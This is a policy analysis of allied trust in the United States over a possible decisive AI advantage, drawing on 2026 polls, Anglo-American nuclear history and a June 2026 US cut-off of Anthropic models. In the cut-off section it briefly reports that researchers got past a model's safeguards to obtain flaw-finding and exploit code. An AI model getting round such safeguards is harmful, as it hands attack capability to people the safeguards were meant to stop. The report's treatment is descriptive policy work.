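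#### Uncertainty

Patell and Guest list three things an adversary might doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would want to use it to destroy other states. Allies can have the same doubts, which together reduce the danger considerably.

Suppose a weaker ally sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible. If it is, the ally sees a 40% chance that the United States will get it and, if the United States does, a 10% chance that it would abuse it. The ally's estimate of the chance of abuse is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%. The second and third figures assume that the earlier conditions have come true, so multiplying the three does not require the events to be independent.

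These illustrative figures show how an ally could take the danger seriously and still not act on it. A hedge whose drawbacks equalled 5% of the harm it would prevent would not be worthwhile against a 2% risk. The ally might even prefer to help the United States if it saw a 20% chance that a hostile state would get the advantage instead, and a 50% chance that this state would abuse it. The danger from the hostile state would then be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%.

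The reassurance is fragile, however. If progress in AI research raised the first two figures to 90% and 80%, the overall risk of abuse by the United States would rise to 7.2%, even if the ally's trust in it did not change. If the technical outlook stayed the same but the ally came to see a 30% chance that the United States would abuse a decisive advantage, the overall risk would be 6%. In either case the hedge would be worthwhile. With both changes, the risk would be almost 22%. The calculation also covers only deliberate abuse, not exclusion, war or loss of control.

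Patell and Guest also mention that other countries may take comfort in expecting to catch up, since American restraint would then have to last only until they do. That expectation is reasonable for a temporary lead, but not for a decisive advantage, which by definition lasts.

### How far allies trust the United States now

Trust in the United States has fallen steeply since 2022 in most allied countries. Pew Research Center interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026, and *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers with those given during Joe Biden's presidency. The table shows the share of people in ten allied countries who called the United States a very or somewhat reliable partner.

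| Country | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 88% | 41% |
| Poland | 85% | 57% |
| Canada | 83% | 35% |
| Germany | 83% | 39% |
| South Korea | 83% | 57% |
| Britain | 82% | 49% |
| Australia | 79% | 37% |
| Japan | 76% | 59% |
| France | 62% | 27% |
| Hungary | 59% | 65% |

Pew changed its interviewing methods in Australia, Hungary and Poland, so comparisons over time are less exact there. Most or all of the interviews in each country also took place after the war with Iran had begun, and Wike and colleagues find signs that attitudes worsened in some countries as the war went on. But the falls in Canada, Germany and the Netherlands are far too large to be easily explained by differences in method or a short-term reaction to the war.

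*Home Alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026) reports a European Council on Foreign Relations poll of 19,481 people in 15 European countries, conducted from 30 April to 19 May. Only 11% saw the United States as an ally, down from 22% in November 2024. Half called it a "necessary partner", and 25% a rival or an adversary. Majorities in every country thought the United States would not help them if they were attacked, which is the classic fear of abandonment.

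A third survey from the same month, by the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC (2026), found less distrust of the United States. Of its European respondents, 54% considered the United States a reliable partner and 35% a threat to security. The choice of countries probably explains much of the difference. GLOBSEC surveyed 14 countries, most of them in Central and Eastern Europe, where Russia is closer and trust in Washington is higher. BSt Europe finds that 60% of Romanians and 58% of Poles call the United States trustworthy, compared with 30% of people in France and 25% in Germany.

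The interviews for these three spring surveys ended before the American cut-off of AI models in June 2026. Distrust has continued to grow since then. *Most EU Citizens Do Not See the US as a Trustworthy Partner* (Bernama, 2026) reported that 58% of people in the EU called the United States untrustworthy in a March survey of more than 18,000 adults across all 27 member states. BSt Europe put the figure at 64% in October, ten points higher than in September 2025. The newest figure comes from *Americans Increasingly See Strains in U.S.-Germany Ties as Germans Remain Pessimistic* (Lippert, 2026), which reported on 23 November that 77% of Germans described relations with the United States as bad. Distrust was already rising before June, so we cannot tell from these later figures how much the cut-off added to it.

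Asian allies have also become more doubtful, though less so than Western Europeans. *How South Koreans view their relationship with the U.S.* (DeSilver, 2026) reported in August that most South Koreans had an unfavourable opinion of the United States for the first time in over twenty years. Yet 57% of South Koreans still considered it a reliable partner in Pew's spring survey, so people can dislike an ally and still expect it to keep its commitments.

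Distrust has not led most Europeans to want a break with the United States. Kobzová and Zerka find that only 29% favour replacing NATO with a purely European defence organisation, and about as many oppose it. In BSt Europe's survey, 73% want Europe to go its own way, but 62% also support a deeper partnership with the United States whoever governs it. Americans have doubts too. Smeltz reports that 47% of them expect European allies to help defend the United States if it is attacked, down from 62% a year earlier.

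#### Opinion changes with the president

Public polls are imperfect evidence of what governments think, and these questions concerned general reliability and defence, not what the United States would do with a decisive AI advantage. Polls are better evidence of type shift. Pew has often asked Germans whether the United States takes the interests of countries like theirs into account. In 2007, under George W. Bush, 27% said it did. The figure was 54% in 2009 under Barack Obama, 19% in 2018 under Donald Trump, 60% in 2023 under Biden and 23% in 2026. To the German public, the United States has changed character several times in less than twenty years, while its treaty obligations stayed the same.

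Majorities in nine of the countries the European Council on Foreign Relations surveyed, including Britain, France and Germany, think relations will improve under a new president, although between 17% and 36% of people in the countries Smeltz lists think the damage may last longer. Expecting relations to improve is a sensible reason for patience in ordinary disputes, but it is less helpful when one ally could gain a decisive advantage. The government in office at the time might use the advantage before voters could vote that government out, and a friendlier government might later hand the same power to a hostile one.

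#### Greenland

Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark, a founding member of NATO. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Trump refused to rule out military or economic pressure to acquire it. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that opposed him, then withdrew the threat and said he would not use force. Smeltz still lists renewed American threats to acquire the island, and threats to annex Canada, among the later causes of European distrust. Pew Research Center's *European views of Trump and the U.S. are especially negative* reports that a median of 85% across ten European countries disapproved of Trump's handling of Greenland. NATO members restated their commitment to Article 5 at the 2026 summit in Ankara, but that does little to settle one member's demand for another's territory.

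The dispute is the best available evidence against the view that a leading ally has nothing to gain from coercing its friends. The United States already had a military base in Greenland and broad rights to use the island for defence, but its president still wanted ownership. The dispute also supports the first premise of the commitment problem, since the United States stopped short of force while it still had much to lose from a break with Europe. Nobody outside the administration can be sure how much that risk affected the decision, but a Danish government has good reason to ask what the United States would have done without it.

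#### The pause in intelligence for Ukraine

In early March 2025, days after Trump and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, quarrelled in public at the White House, the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and then stopped sharing intelligence with it. The satellite company Maxar also blocked Ukrainian users from an American government imagery service. Washington lifted the suspension on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

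Ukraine is a partner of the United States but has no defence treaty with it, so the pause broke no alliance commitment and is only indirect evidence of how Washington would treat Japan or Britain. It is relevant to them because an ally that uses AI models on American servers depends on the United States in much the same way as Ukraine depends on it for intelligence. Ukraine could stockpile ammunition in case deliveries stopped, but it still needed new intelligence every week. A supplier can cut off access to AI models within hours, without using force or formally leaving a treaty.

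## How allies treated one another over the atomic bomb

From 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Britain, its closest ally, had helped to develop them and had a written agreement with it about their use. This is the closest precedent for an alliance in which one member alone holds a weapon that might be decisive. The alliance survived, and the United States did not use the bomb to subjugate its allies. But it stopped sharing its nuclear knowledge with Britain within a year of the war's end, and both Britain and France decided they needed their own bombs.

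### The wartime bargain

In 1941, after a committee of its scientists had worked out how to make a uranium bomb, Britain became the first state to decide to acquire one. The historian Andrew Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, describes how Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, argued against leaving the work to the Americans. His reason was the commitment problem. He thought that whoever owned a plant for enriching uranium could dictate terms to the rest of the world. However much he trusted his neighbour, he wrote, "I am very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

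President Franklin Roosevelt soon proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead in the science and showed no enthusiasm. A year later the United States had a huge programme, the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The minister in charge warned Churchill that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". By then American officials were reluctant to let British scientists into the project. Britain could probably have got better terms in 1941, when it still knew things the Americans did not.

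Roosevelt and Churchill settled the matter in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which had five main terms:

- Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to third parties without the other's consent.
- The American president would decide what share Britain received of any industrial or commercial benefits after the war.
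- A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work and allocate scarce materials.

The first term addressed the fear of domination, and the second addressed the fear of being drawn into an ally's nuclear war. The terms for sharing knowledge were less generous to Britain. Scientists working on the same research would exchange ideas fully, but the two sides would arrange case by case any exchange about large plants, which Britain did not know how to build.

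The agreement also left unclear how long the sharing would last, so in 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a second paper promising full collaboration after the war "until terminated by joint agreement". According to Brown, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about it. He died in April 1945, and the promise had no effect.

### The American law of 1946

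After the war, Congress had to decide who would control the American nuclear programme. Senator Brien McMahon's bill at first allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and supporters of secrecy gained influence. Congress renamed the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information". The Atomic Energy Act, which President Harry Truman signed that August, made passing on restricted nuclear data punishable by death. It covered civilian as well as military information and had no exception for allies.

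Few in Congress knew what Roosevelt had promised. According to the encyclopedia entry *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, McMahon told Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." He may have overestimated his colleagues' goodwill. When members of Congress learned of the wartime arrangements in 1947, they were unhappy that Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb and was receiving half the uranium from the Congo. An earlier disclosure might have led them to cancel the arrangements sooner. Either way, Britain could not hold Congress to a promise that a president had made in secret.

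The two governments concluded a replacement agreement in January 1948. Britain gave up its veto and some of its uranium, and in return the United States was to provide technical information. The Americans got what they wanted at once, but the information depended on their continued goodwill. Sharing it soon became controversial in Washington, where officials had learned that Britain was going to build its own bomb. Any remaining prospect of a joint programme ended in February 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, turned out to have spied for the Soviet Union.

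### Britain builds its own

In January 1947, a small group of British ministers met in secret and decided to build an atomic bomb. They left out the main economic ministers, who might have objected to the cost. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued, "We could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". Brown concludes that Britain acted partly because it feared the Soviet Union, but also because it distrusted the United States and wanted to remain a great power. Some ministers and officials also feared that the United States would withdraw from Europe, as it had after the First World War.

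Britain did not test its own bomb until October 1952. Meanwhile, the British grew more afraid of being drawn into an American war. American bombers had been in Britain since 1948 without any clear agreement about when they could attack, and the British did not know the American war plan, although the bases made their country a likely target. In 1950, during the Korean War, Truman assured Prime Minister Clement Attlee that he had not authorised the use of atomic bombs. Truman was apparently ready to promise to seek British consent first, but his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, stopped him.

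A British bomb did not restore the veto or protect Britain from other kinds of American pressure. In 1956 Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt, whose government had taken over the Suez Canal. Lanoszka (2018) notes in *Atomic Assurance* that President Dwight Eisenhower threatened to undermine the pound in order to restrain Britain. Britain's few bombs were no defense against this financial pressure, which is the clearest case in the period of the United States coercing a close ally.

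### The return of cooperation

Relations recovered quickly. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which suggested that Soviet missiles might soon be able to reach American cities. Eisenhower now wanted help from allied scientists, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan proposed that the United States and Britain pool their efforts. In July 1958 the two countries signed the *Agreement for Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence*, usually called the Mutual Defence Agreement.

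The promises in the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement were much more cautious than those of 1943. Each country would share information only if it judged that doing so would help its own defence without unreasonable risk. The United States would sell Britain a nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, but neither country would transfer atomic weapons to the other. With a year's notice, either could end the exchange of information after ten years, or at five-year intervals after that. Britain got no veto over American weapons. *A matter of joint decision* explains that a separate understanding, the Murphy–Dean Agreement, set out how the two governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain.

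This cautious agreement has outlived all the more generous ones. In 2024 the two governments were amending it to last indefinitely, according to Nonproarchive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024), although cooperation under it had fluctuated. One likely reason it lasted is that it was public and Congress had changed the 1946 Act to permit it. Another is that the United States no longer gained much by refusing. In 1952 an American congressman had dismissed an exchange with Britain as trading a horse for a rabbit. By 1958 Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the agreement's opening lines state that both countries had made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons.

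We cannot tell how much the British bomb contributed to the agreement, because Sputnik and the wish to repair relations after Suez were reasons to reach one at the same time. Britain had also tested its first bomb almost six years before it got the agreement. The case therefore does not establish that an ally has to build a technology itself before its partner will share it.

### Skybolt and Nassau

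Sharing made Britain dependent on the United States in a new way. Britain could make warheads, but its own missile projects went badly, so it arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile that bombers could launch from a safe distance. Macmillan's government made its nuclear force depend on it. Skybolt failed early tests, and in late 1962 President John F. Kennedy decided to cancel it.

Kennedy had technical reasons, since the United States had better missiles available, but Lanoszka considers the crisis political. American officials disliked independent European nuclear forces and hoped to bring them into a joint NATO force. In London, a decision about an American weapons budget looked like an attempt to end Britain's status as a nuclear power.

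Macmillan and Kennedy met at Nassau, in the Bahamas, that December. According to their *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy offered to continue Skybolt if Britain paid half the remaining development costs, and then suggested another missile, Hound Dog. Macmillan declined both. They settled on Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. The United States would supply the missiles, and Britain would build the submarines and warheads. Britain would assign this force to NATO, except where its government decided that "supreme national interests are at stake".

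The Spectator (1962), a British magazine, immediately argued that under that exception Britain had lost its independent force if Washington judged when such interests were at stake, and that the assignment to NATO meant little if London did. The wording favoured London, and in practice Britain kept the ability to fire its missiles without American permission, though it still depended on the United States for the missiles themselves. The American diplomat George Ball later urged President Lyndon Johnson to use Britain's economic weakness to end its nuclear force, but Johnson decided against it because he wanted British help elsewhere in the world.

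The Nassau agreement addressed Britain's fear of being abandoned in a war, because Britain could still retaliate alone, but it left Britain dependent on the United States, which could change its mind about supplying the missiles. Britain had no contract that could have forced Kennedy to replace Skybolt. Macmillan got a good replacement partly because Kennedy valued the alliance and did not want to humiliate him.

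### Why France wanted an independent force

French officials drew a different conclusion from similar experiences. Lanoszka dates the first official groups working towards a bomb to late 1954, before Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958. France had recently lost a war in Indochina, where the United States had refused to use nuclear weapons on its behalf. American strategy in Europe now relied heavily on nuclear weapons, and the head of the French armed forces expected that only countries with their own would keep a real say in common defence plans. The American response to Suez strengthened French doubts about the United States.

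In 1959 de Gaulle asked Eisenhower whether future American presidents would risk the destruction of their own cities to keep Berlin, Brussels and Paris free. No promise could settle this, because a president would have to keep it only when Soviet missiles could already destroy New York. France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960.

Time's *Beyond Skybolt* reported that after Nassau, Kennedy offered France Polaris missiles on the same terms as Britain. De Gaulle refused, and in 1966 he withdrew France from NATO's integrated military command, though not from the treaty. He was able to do this because the French economy grew about twice as fast as Britain's between 1950 and 1973, and because France did not need American technology to keep its nuclear force running, so Washington had little to threaten it with. By the late 1960s, Washington was seeking French cooperation on nuclear weapons.

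France's independent nuclear force addressed its fear of abandonment fairly well, since an attacker could no longer count on France to wait for an American decision. It did less to make France independent in general. The historians Badalassi and Gloriant call the idea that the bomb had fully restored French independence "partially illusory". American troops in West Germany still protected France, whether or not it took part in NATO's command.

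### What kept other allies from building bombs

Most American allies never built a bomb, although many considered it. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites a count by the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy in which 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The United States used both reassurances and threats to stop them.

#### Troops stationed abroad

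Lanoszka argues that allies trust American troops on their soil more than written promises or American nuclear weapons stationed there. Troops can fight, and the United States would find it hard to stay out of a war in which its soldiers were dying. Their presence addresses the fear of abandonment in a way that both allies and adversaries can see.

But a government can withdraw troops it has stationed in an allied country. In July 1956 rumours spread that Eisenhower would cut the American army by a third, and West Germany soon joined France and Italy in a short-lived project to develop nuclear weapons. In 1970 Richard Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee, who feared that the United States would sacrifice South Korea to its own wider interests, then began a secret nuclear weapons programme.

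*Stuck Onshore* (2024) recounts how American governments tried and failed to bring their troops home from Western Europe in the first decade of the Cold War. Troops were therefore a fairly durable commitment, but not always enough to satisfy an ally. West Germany hosted hundreds of thousands of American soldiers and was still interested in having its own bomb.

#### Shared control of warheads

From 1958 Britain hosted American Thor missiles under a "dual-key" system. Britain owned the missiles and its crews operated them, while Americans kept custody of the warheads, so neither country could fire the missiles alone. This gave Britain a real veto over the missiles but not over American bombers at British bases, and many people in Britain objected.

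NATO extended a similar arrangement to other members. The United States stored warheads in West Germany and elsewhere for allied forces to use in wartime, but only if the American president released them. Allies could train with the weapons and knew they were nearby, which eased the fear of abandonment. The arrangement gave them no say over the much larger forces in the United States.

The Americans then proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet with crews from several NATO countries and Polaris missiles under joint control. It would have given West Germany a say in nuclear decisions without a bomb of its own. Johnson's government dropped the idea in the mid-1960s, and Miller notes that West German leaders then began to consider nuclear weapons again. The promise of shared control had apparently become part of what reassured them, so withdrawing it did harm.

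#### The Nuclear Planning Group

In December 1966, NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, in which defence ministers discuss where to keep nuclear weapons, when NATO might use them and how to consult in a crisis. West Germany had a permanent seat from the start, while France stayed out. The group mainly addressed the fear that the United States would plan for a nuclear war on allied territory without telling the allies. Ministers could question these plans and help write guidelines before a crisis began.

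NATO's Nuclear Planning Group gave allies influence but no veto, and a president under attack might have only minutes to consult anyone. The group still outlasted the Multilateral Force, probably because it required the United States to give up much less. In 1969 West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The group may have made that easier, but the United States was also putting pressure on West Germany in those years.

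#### Pressure

Gavin (2015) finds in *Strategies of Inhibition* that the United States worked to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons to "friend and foe alike". The policy mainly addressed American fears, such as being drawn into a nuclear war that an ally had started. American threats to withdraw protection made abandonment more likely for the ally.

Historians disagree about how well American security guarantees worked on West Germany. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that guarantees alone were not enough, and that West Germany agreed to forgo nuclear weapons because the United States also threatened to abandon it. Lanoszka gives more weight to German domestic politics and points out that the country avoided clear promises for years while acquiring technology that could have helped it make a bomb. Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?*,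 reports that Germans are again debating nuclear weapons.

The record is clearer for South Korea. Burr (2017) published declassified American documents in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*. In 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that South Korean defence planners wanted nuclear weapons, citing their growing doubts about American commitments. South Korea was negotiating to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The South Korean ambassador argued that the plant was too small for weapons, until an American official calculated that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

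Canada added to the American pressure by making a reactor sale conditional on South Korea's joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A French official indicated that France would accept cancellation of its company's contract if the company received compensation. Washington also threatened to break the alliance, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Park suspended the programme in 1976, but some work continued, and South Korea kept breaching nuclear safeguards into the early 1980s. Jimmy Carter's plans to withdraw more American troops had meanwhile revived South Korea's original fear of abandonment.

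Taiwan, which had an American defence treaty until the end of 1979, was even more dependent on the United States and just as persistent. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) shows Taiwan resisting repeated American demands. Taiwan gave assurances in the 1970s, but the United States then discovered a secret enrichment programme and shut it down in 1978. More suspicious work followed in the 1980s, until a senior Taiwanese nuclear official who was working with American intelligence defected and revealed it. Taiwan's president complained that Washington treated his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

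Bell (2023) judges these American efforts successful overall, and neither South Korea nor Taiwan has a bomb. Lanoszka is more sceptical, because it is much easier to keep an ally from wanting a bomb than to stop it once it has started pursuing one. Some allies also gave up for their own reasons. Australia became interested in nuclear weapons as Britain prepared to withdraw its forces from Southeast Asia. It joined the treaty in 1973 under a new government that opposed nuclear weapons and preferred to spend the money on health and education.

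### How far the comparison applies to AI

For four years the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb. It could have threatened any other country with it, but it used its power to rebuild Western Europe, and it even wanted France and West Germany to become strong enough to defend themselves. This is comforting in one respect, because it supports the view that a leading ally has little to gain from dominating the others.

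The atomic monopoly did not give the United States a decisive advantage. The country had few bombs at first, and it needed British bases for its bombers and Congolese uranium to make more bombs. Its restraint in those years is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat allies it no longer needed. The fear of exclusion did come true in 1946, while the United States still had good reasons to keep Britain friendly.

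A lead in AI might also last longer than the American nuclear monopoly did. The law that shut out Britain did not preserve that monopoly, because Soviet scientists built their own bomb with help from Fuchs and other spies. Britain could later protect itself with a far smaller arsenal than the American one, because being able to destroy Moscow was enough to deter an attack. An ally with the world's third-best AI might have no comparable protection, especially if the gap kept growing.

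The nuclear precedent is even less reassuring given how quickly AI can change. Britain took nearly six years to go from deciding to build a bomb to testing one, and another six to regain American cooperation. Those delays were tolerable because nuclear arsenals grew slowly. Leading AI models can change substantially within months, much faster than an ally could build a large data centre.

Allies might also know less about a partner's AI than they did about its atomic weapons. In the 1940s atomic scientists insisted that there was no single secret to the bomb, only technical and industrial barriers. A nuclear test also leaves radioactive traces that other countries can detect, while a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without any such signal. But a spy who copied the model's weights would have a working system, whereas Fuchs could only give the Soviet Union knowledge,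 and it still had to build the factories and bombs.

The largest practical difference between the bomb and AI may be ownership. The American government owned the bomb, and no British bank or hospital relied on it when Congress ended the exchange. Private companies own the leading AI models and sell them abroad, so they have a commercial reason to oppose a cut-off, but a cut-off would also disrupt ordinary work in allied countries at once. Allies have also had decades to negotiate terms on nuclear matters. The Spectator Australia noted in June 2026 that the United States trusted its allies with its nuclear submarine technology, yet had just cut them off from a commercial AI model.

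## The American cut-off of AI models in June 2026

On the afternoon of Friday, 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without an American licence. The order made no exception for allies. That evening, Anthropic switched off both models for every user. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later. According to the research firm Gartner, cited in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

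### Restricted access before June

Few allies had been able to use Mythos even before the cut-off. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic reported that it had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Because the same skill could help defenders repair systems or attackers break into them, Anthropic gave the model only to about 50 organisations, in a programme for defensive work called Project Glasswing.

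Britain had the best access to the model of the allied governments. Its AI Security Institute tested the model in April and found that it was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency had only talked with Anthropic and had no direct access. The European Commission's AI Office would not say whether it had the model.

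The White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

At the start of June, access was nevertheless about to widen. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, each first having to meet security requirements. ACS's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*, citing the Financial Times, listed France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea among the countries, and NATO among the recipients. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be the first EU body with access. The cut-off came ten days after Anthropic's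 announcement.

### The order and the security concern

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 went to the general public, with strong safeguards that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. American officials and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release.

The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Reuters saw the letter, and Dawn carried its report as *US saw risk of Anthropic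 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans' access too. Its older models stayed available.

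Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit. If these results are right, a foreign intelligence service would have gained nothing new from the Amazon technique. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

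Administration officials, however, say Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had also spent two months saying publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so officials had some reason to worry about a hole in the safeguards of its publicly released counterpart.

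### Why treating remote access as an export was new

American export law covers goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the June order:

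- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows Commerce to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- A separate regulation allows Commerce to inform a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

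Commerce sends such notices privately, in what lawyers call "is informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly used them to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The June letter instead covered every foreign person in every country. Commerce may have made it this broad because a Chinese or Russian agent could open an account almost anywhere, but that would not explain why it did not exempt allied governments.

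The larger novelty of the June order was that it treated the mere use of a model as an export. A customer who uses Fable 5 sends text to a data centre and receives text back, while the model weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. An American rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, would have controlled the weights of advanced models.

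Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give Commerce authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that legislators thought the department did not yet have that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the public notice process in the 2018 Act and had judged other companies' models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Allied governments could raise such questions only through diplomacy.

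### The G7 and the "trusted partner" talks

The G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June. Delegates raised the cut-off with Lutnick at the opening dinner, according to the Reuters report *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). They discussed a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban.

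One diplomat said these partners could be countries or companies. The choice matters a great deal to a weaker ally. If Washington trusted Japan as a country, the Japanese government could decide which Japanese banks and ministries needed the models most. If Washington approved companies one by one, it could accept a Japanese bank and turn down a Japanese ministry, and the alliance would have little effect on who got access.

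On the last day the leaders promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish news report. The G7 has no formal powers, and the trusted-partner scheme did not get past discussion. At a closed lunch with the leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that nothing binding came of it.

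Allied leaders mostly asked for access and avoided threats. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that Europe and the United States shared an interest in people and companies being able to use the best models safely. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said more bluntly that "it is never a good idea to have one option." Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

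### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Diplomats had used the same phrase at Evian, but Anthropic described the approved partners as a set of American organisations. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable.

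On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It did so at the government's request, without an export order. An ally that studied only the published rules would therefore have missed one way Washington was deciding who could use frontier models.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong users, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. By then Anthropic had trained a safeguard that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised American officials earlier access to future models and the computing power to test them.

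| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Available to the public | Available to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for approved American organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts controls; back worldwide the next day | Commerce lifts controls; Anthropic still coordinating with the government over international partners |

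From 30 June, Anthropic no longer legally needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a German or Japanese organisation, but in practice it still worked out with the American government which foreign partners would get it (last row).

### Requests from Brussels and the NATO summit

The EU wanted a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and models, not just restored service. Roberto Viola, its most senior digital policy official, made this his main request when he went to Washington in late June to sign Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. He did not get even an informal guarantee, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank.

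On 1 July European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU was still seeking access to Mythos through Project Glasswing and meanwhile had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. An EU delegation was in the United States to arrange a dialogue on technology, including frontier models. Regnier added that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which quotes these remarks, reports no American offer to trade access for changes in European law.

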